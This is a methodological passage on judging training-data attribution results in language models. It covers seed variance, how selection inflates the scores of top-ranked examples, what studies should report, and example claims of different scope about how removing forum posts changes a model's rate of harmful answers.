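*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) allows a rough estimate for pretraining. It reports results for language models with 300 million weights, five for each condition. The final loss had a standard deviation of 0.0082 when both the initialization and the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the initialization varied, and 0.0072 when only the order varied. The differences between the squares of these numbers imply that about 23% of the variance comes from initialization, 14% from order and 63% from their combination. By this estimate,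 a four-by-three design would be equivalent to about six independent runs. But with only five models per condition, each standard deviation is uncertain by about a third, so the true number could be much closer to three or to twelve. The proportions may also be different in fine-tuning.

Giving each of the twelve runs its own initialization and data order avoids the problem without extra training. A crossed design is more useful for finding out which of the two causes the variation.

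Fine-tuning runs also share the pretrained model they start from. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) is a good example of how to report this. It repeats the last stage of training with different seeds from one shared starting point, and states that the resulting spread doesn't measure how much results would vary across runs of the full pipeline.

### Why top-ranked examples look stronger than they are

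An example can rank near the top because it has a large effect, because chance raised its score, or both. Suppose the true average effects of 10,000 training examples are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a single run adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 2. The 100 highest scores would average about 6.0, but the true effects of those examples would average only about 1.2. Scoring the same 100 examples on a fresh run would also give an average of about 1.2.

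In this calculation, the true effects of the selected examples are on average a fifth as large as their scores. That fraction is also the correlation between scores from two independent runs, so researchers who have scores from two seeds can estimate how much to reduce the top scores. In the fine-tuned models of Paulo and colleagues, scores from different seeds correlated at 0.75 to 0.85, which implies a reduction of 15% to 25%. In *MathaMAGICal*, the highest correlation between seeds was 0.08, which implies a reduction of more than 90%. These figures are rough because both studies used rank correlations.

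A very small change in training can alter which examples get the highest influence scores. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on handwritten digits twice, changing only the order of two images from the same class. One image received a high score when it came early and a much lower score when it came later. That difference is noise if the claim is about the training recipe rather than a single run.

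Comparing data groups doesn't remove the problem. Suppose a developer tests ten groups that have no effect, and the estimates are independent, each with a standard error of 2.35 points. The largest apparent benefit will be 3.6 points on average.

Choosing queries by their results causes the same error. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of answering each of 500 prompts harmfully, so about 50 prompts produce a harmful answer. The developer deletes some irrelevant data, retrains the model and repeats only those 50 prompts. About five of the new answers will be harmful, so the deletion will seem to have prevented 90% of the harmful answers.

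Fresh runs and fresh queries correct for both kinds of selection:

1. Use the first runs and queries to choose the examples, then write down the list, the planned change and the measured quantity.
2. Train new models with and without those examples, using seeds that played no part in the scoring.
3. Train further models without an equal number of random examples.
4. Test all of them on queries that played no part in the choice.
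5. Report the effect from this second stage as the estimate, even if it is much smaller than the first.

### What to report

Readers need the following information to judge how far a result applies:

- The training data and recipe, including the optimiser, learning rate and number of steps. Changing the learning rate alone can reverse which of two data sets is better.
- The checkpoint. Performance fluctuates during training, so a single checkpoint may catch the model at an unusually good or bad moment. *Signal and Noise* (2025) averages scores over the last few checkpoints of each run before comparing seeds. The fluctuation within one run is cheap to measure, but it doesn't replace a comparison between runs.
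- The measured quantity, with the response or judge, the system prompt, the decoding rule and the meaning of a positive score. Two studies of "harmfulness" may otherwise measure different things.
- How the researchers drew the queries. The formula for the standard error assumes a random sample, so it doesn't apply to prompts that someone picked because they gave striking answers.
- The unit of analysis. Rankings of data groups can be stable when rankings of single documents aren't. The same question arises for queries: Sellam and colleagues had 720 test sentences, but they resampled the 60 occupations when measuring bias, because the bias measure has one value per occupation.
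- The size and kind of data change. Deleting, reweighting and rewriting can have very different effects. Deletion may also shorten training, so Paulo and colleagues repeated some of the remaining examples to keep the number of steps constant. This barely changed their results, which makes shorter training an unlikely explanation.
- Random and simple baselines. Removing the same amount of random data shows what any removal would do. Paulo and colleagues also removed examples according to their length and their training loss, neither of which predicted the change in misalignment well. If a simple measure had worked equally well, there would have been little reason to compute influence.
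- The seeds, including what each one controls, the result of every run and any missing runs. An average can conceal important differences. In an example from Panda and colleagues, removing one training example always raises accuracy by 0.1 points, while removing another raises it by 1 point in a tenth of runs and otherwise does nothing. The averages are equal, but a developer who will retrain only once can count on an improvement only from the first removal.
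- Validation in the same setting, meaning retraining with the same model, recipe and kind of query. A published LDS for the method comes from another setting. Removing only the highest and lowest scorers tests the ends of the ranking, so Paulo and colleagues also trained separate models on each tenth of it. Misalignment was about 20 points above the random baseline for the top tenth and 20 points below it for the bottom tenth, with a generally downward trend in between.
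- Failed checks. Attribution methods often disagree, so trying five and reporting the one that worked is another form of selection. *Attribution Through the Decoder* discloses that one of its results came from a single checkpoint and was overstated, and that another disappeared when the researchers trained again from new starting weights.

Reports from AI developers also use the word "attribution" for tracing an output to features inside the model, not to training examples. For example, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists attribution graphs, which do this, among the tools it used to investigate the model's behaviour. A description of the training data, such as Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, doesn't show which parts of the data caused a particular behaviour.

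### Three model statements

The developer with the forum posts could make claims of different scope, and each needs its own evidence. A claim about a single model might read:

> We retrained this model with the same seed and data order but without the 200 forum posts. Its rate of harmful answers fell by 6 points on a random sample of 500 queries (95% interval: 5.1 to 6.9). We have not tested other seeds.

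Comparing the original run with a same-seed run that leaves out the 200 posts requires a training procedure that gives identical weights when repeated exactly. Otherwise, part of the difference could come from rerunning the training. The comparison also needs a control, because removing any 200 posts may disturb the rest of the run. The developer should retrain several times with the same seed, leaving out a different random set of 200 posts each time, and check whether the rate falls by as much as it did without the original 200. The interval covers only uncertainty from the choice of queries.

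If retraining is too expensive, the developer can still describe the scores:

> EK-FAC gives these 200 posts the highest estimated influence on this reply in this model. We have not retrained the model without them.

A claim about the recipe needs independent runs:

> With this data and fine-tuning recipe, removing the posts lowered the rate of harmful answers by an average of 6 points over three independent pairs of runs (2, 6 and 10 points; 95% interval −4 to 16). Three pairs are too few to establish whether removing the posts lowers or raises the rate on average.

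Ten pairs with the same average and spread would narrow the interval to between 3 and 9 points, which would justify dropping the last sentence. The developer should also remove random posts in a similar number of runs. If the developer chose the 200 posts by score, this statement must be based on new runs. A claim about both pretraining and fine-tuning needs several separately pretrained models.

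For another setting, such as a second model, the developer has to retrain there too:

> We chose 200 posts by their scores in model A and removed them from the training data of model B. Over ten independent pairs of runs, model B's rate of harmful answers fell by an average of 4 points (95% interval: 1 to 7). Removing random posts lowered it by less than 1 point. We have not tested other models.

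A correlation between the two models' scores wouldn't be enough to support this statement. Comparing against a run that filters model B's data by model B's own scores would show how much less effective the other model's scores are.

Claiming that the effect is the same size in both models would require still more evidence. Suppose ten pairs of runs give a fall of 6 points in model A and 4 in model B, each with a standard error of 1.34. If the two estimates are independent, their difference of 2 points has a standard error of 1.9 and a 95% interval of about −2 to 6, so the effect in model B could be anywhere from 6 points smaller than in model A to 2 points larger. The developer could report that removing the posts helped in both models, but would have too little evidence to say that it helped them equally.
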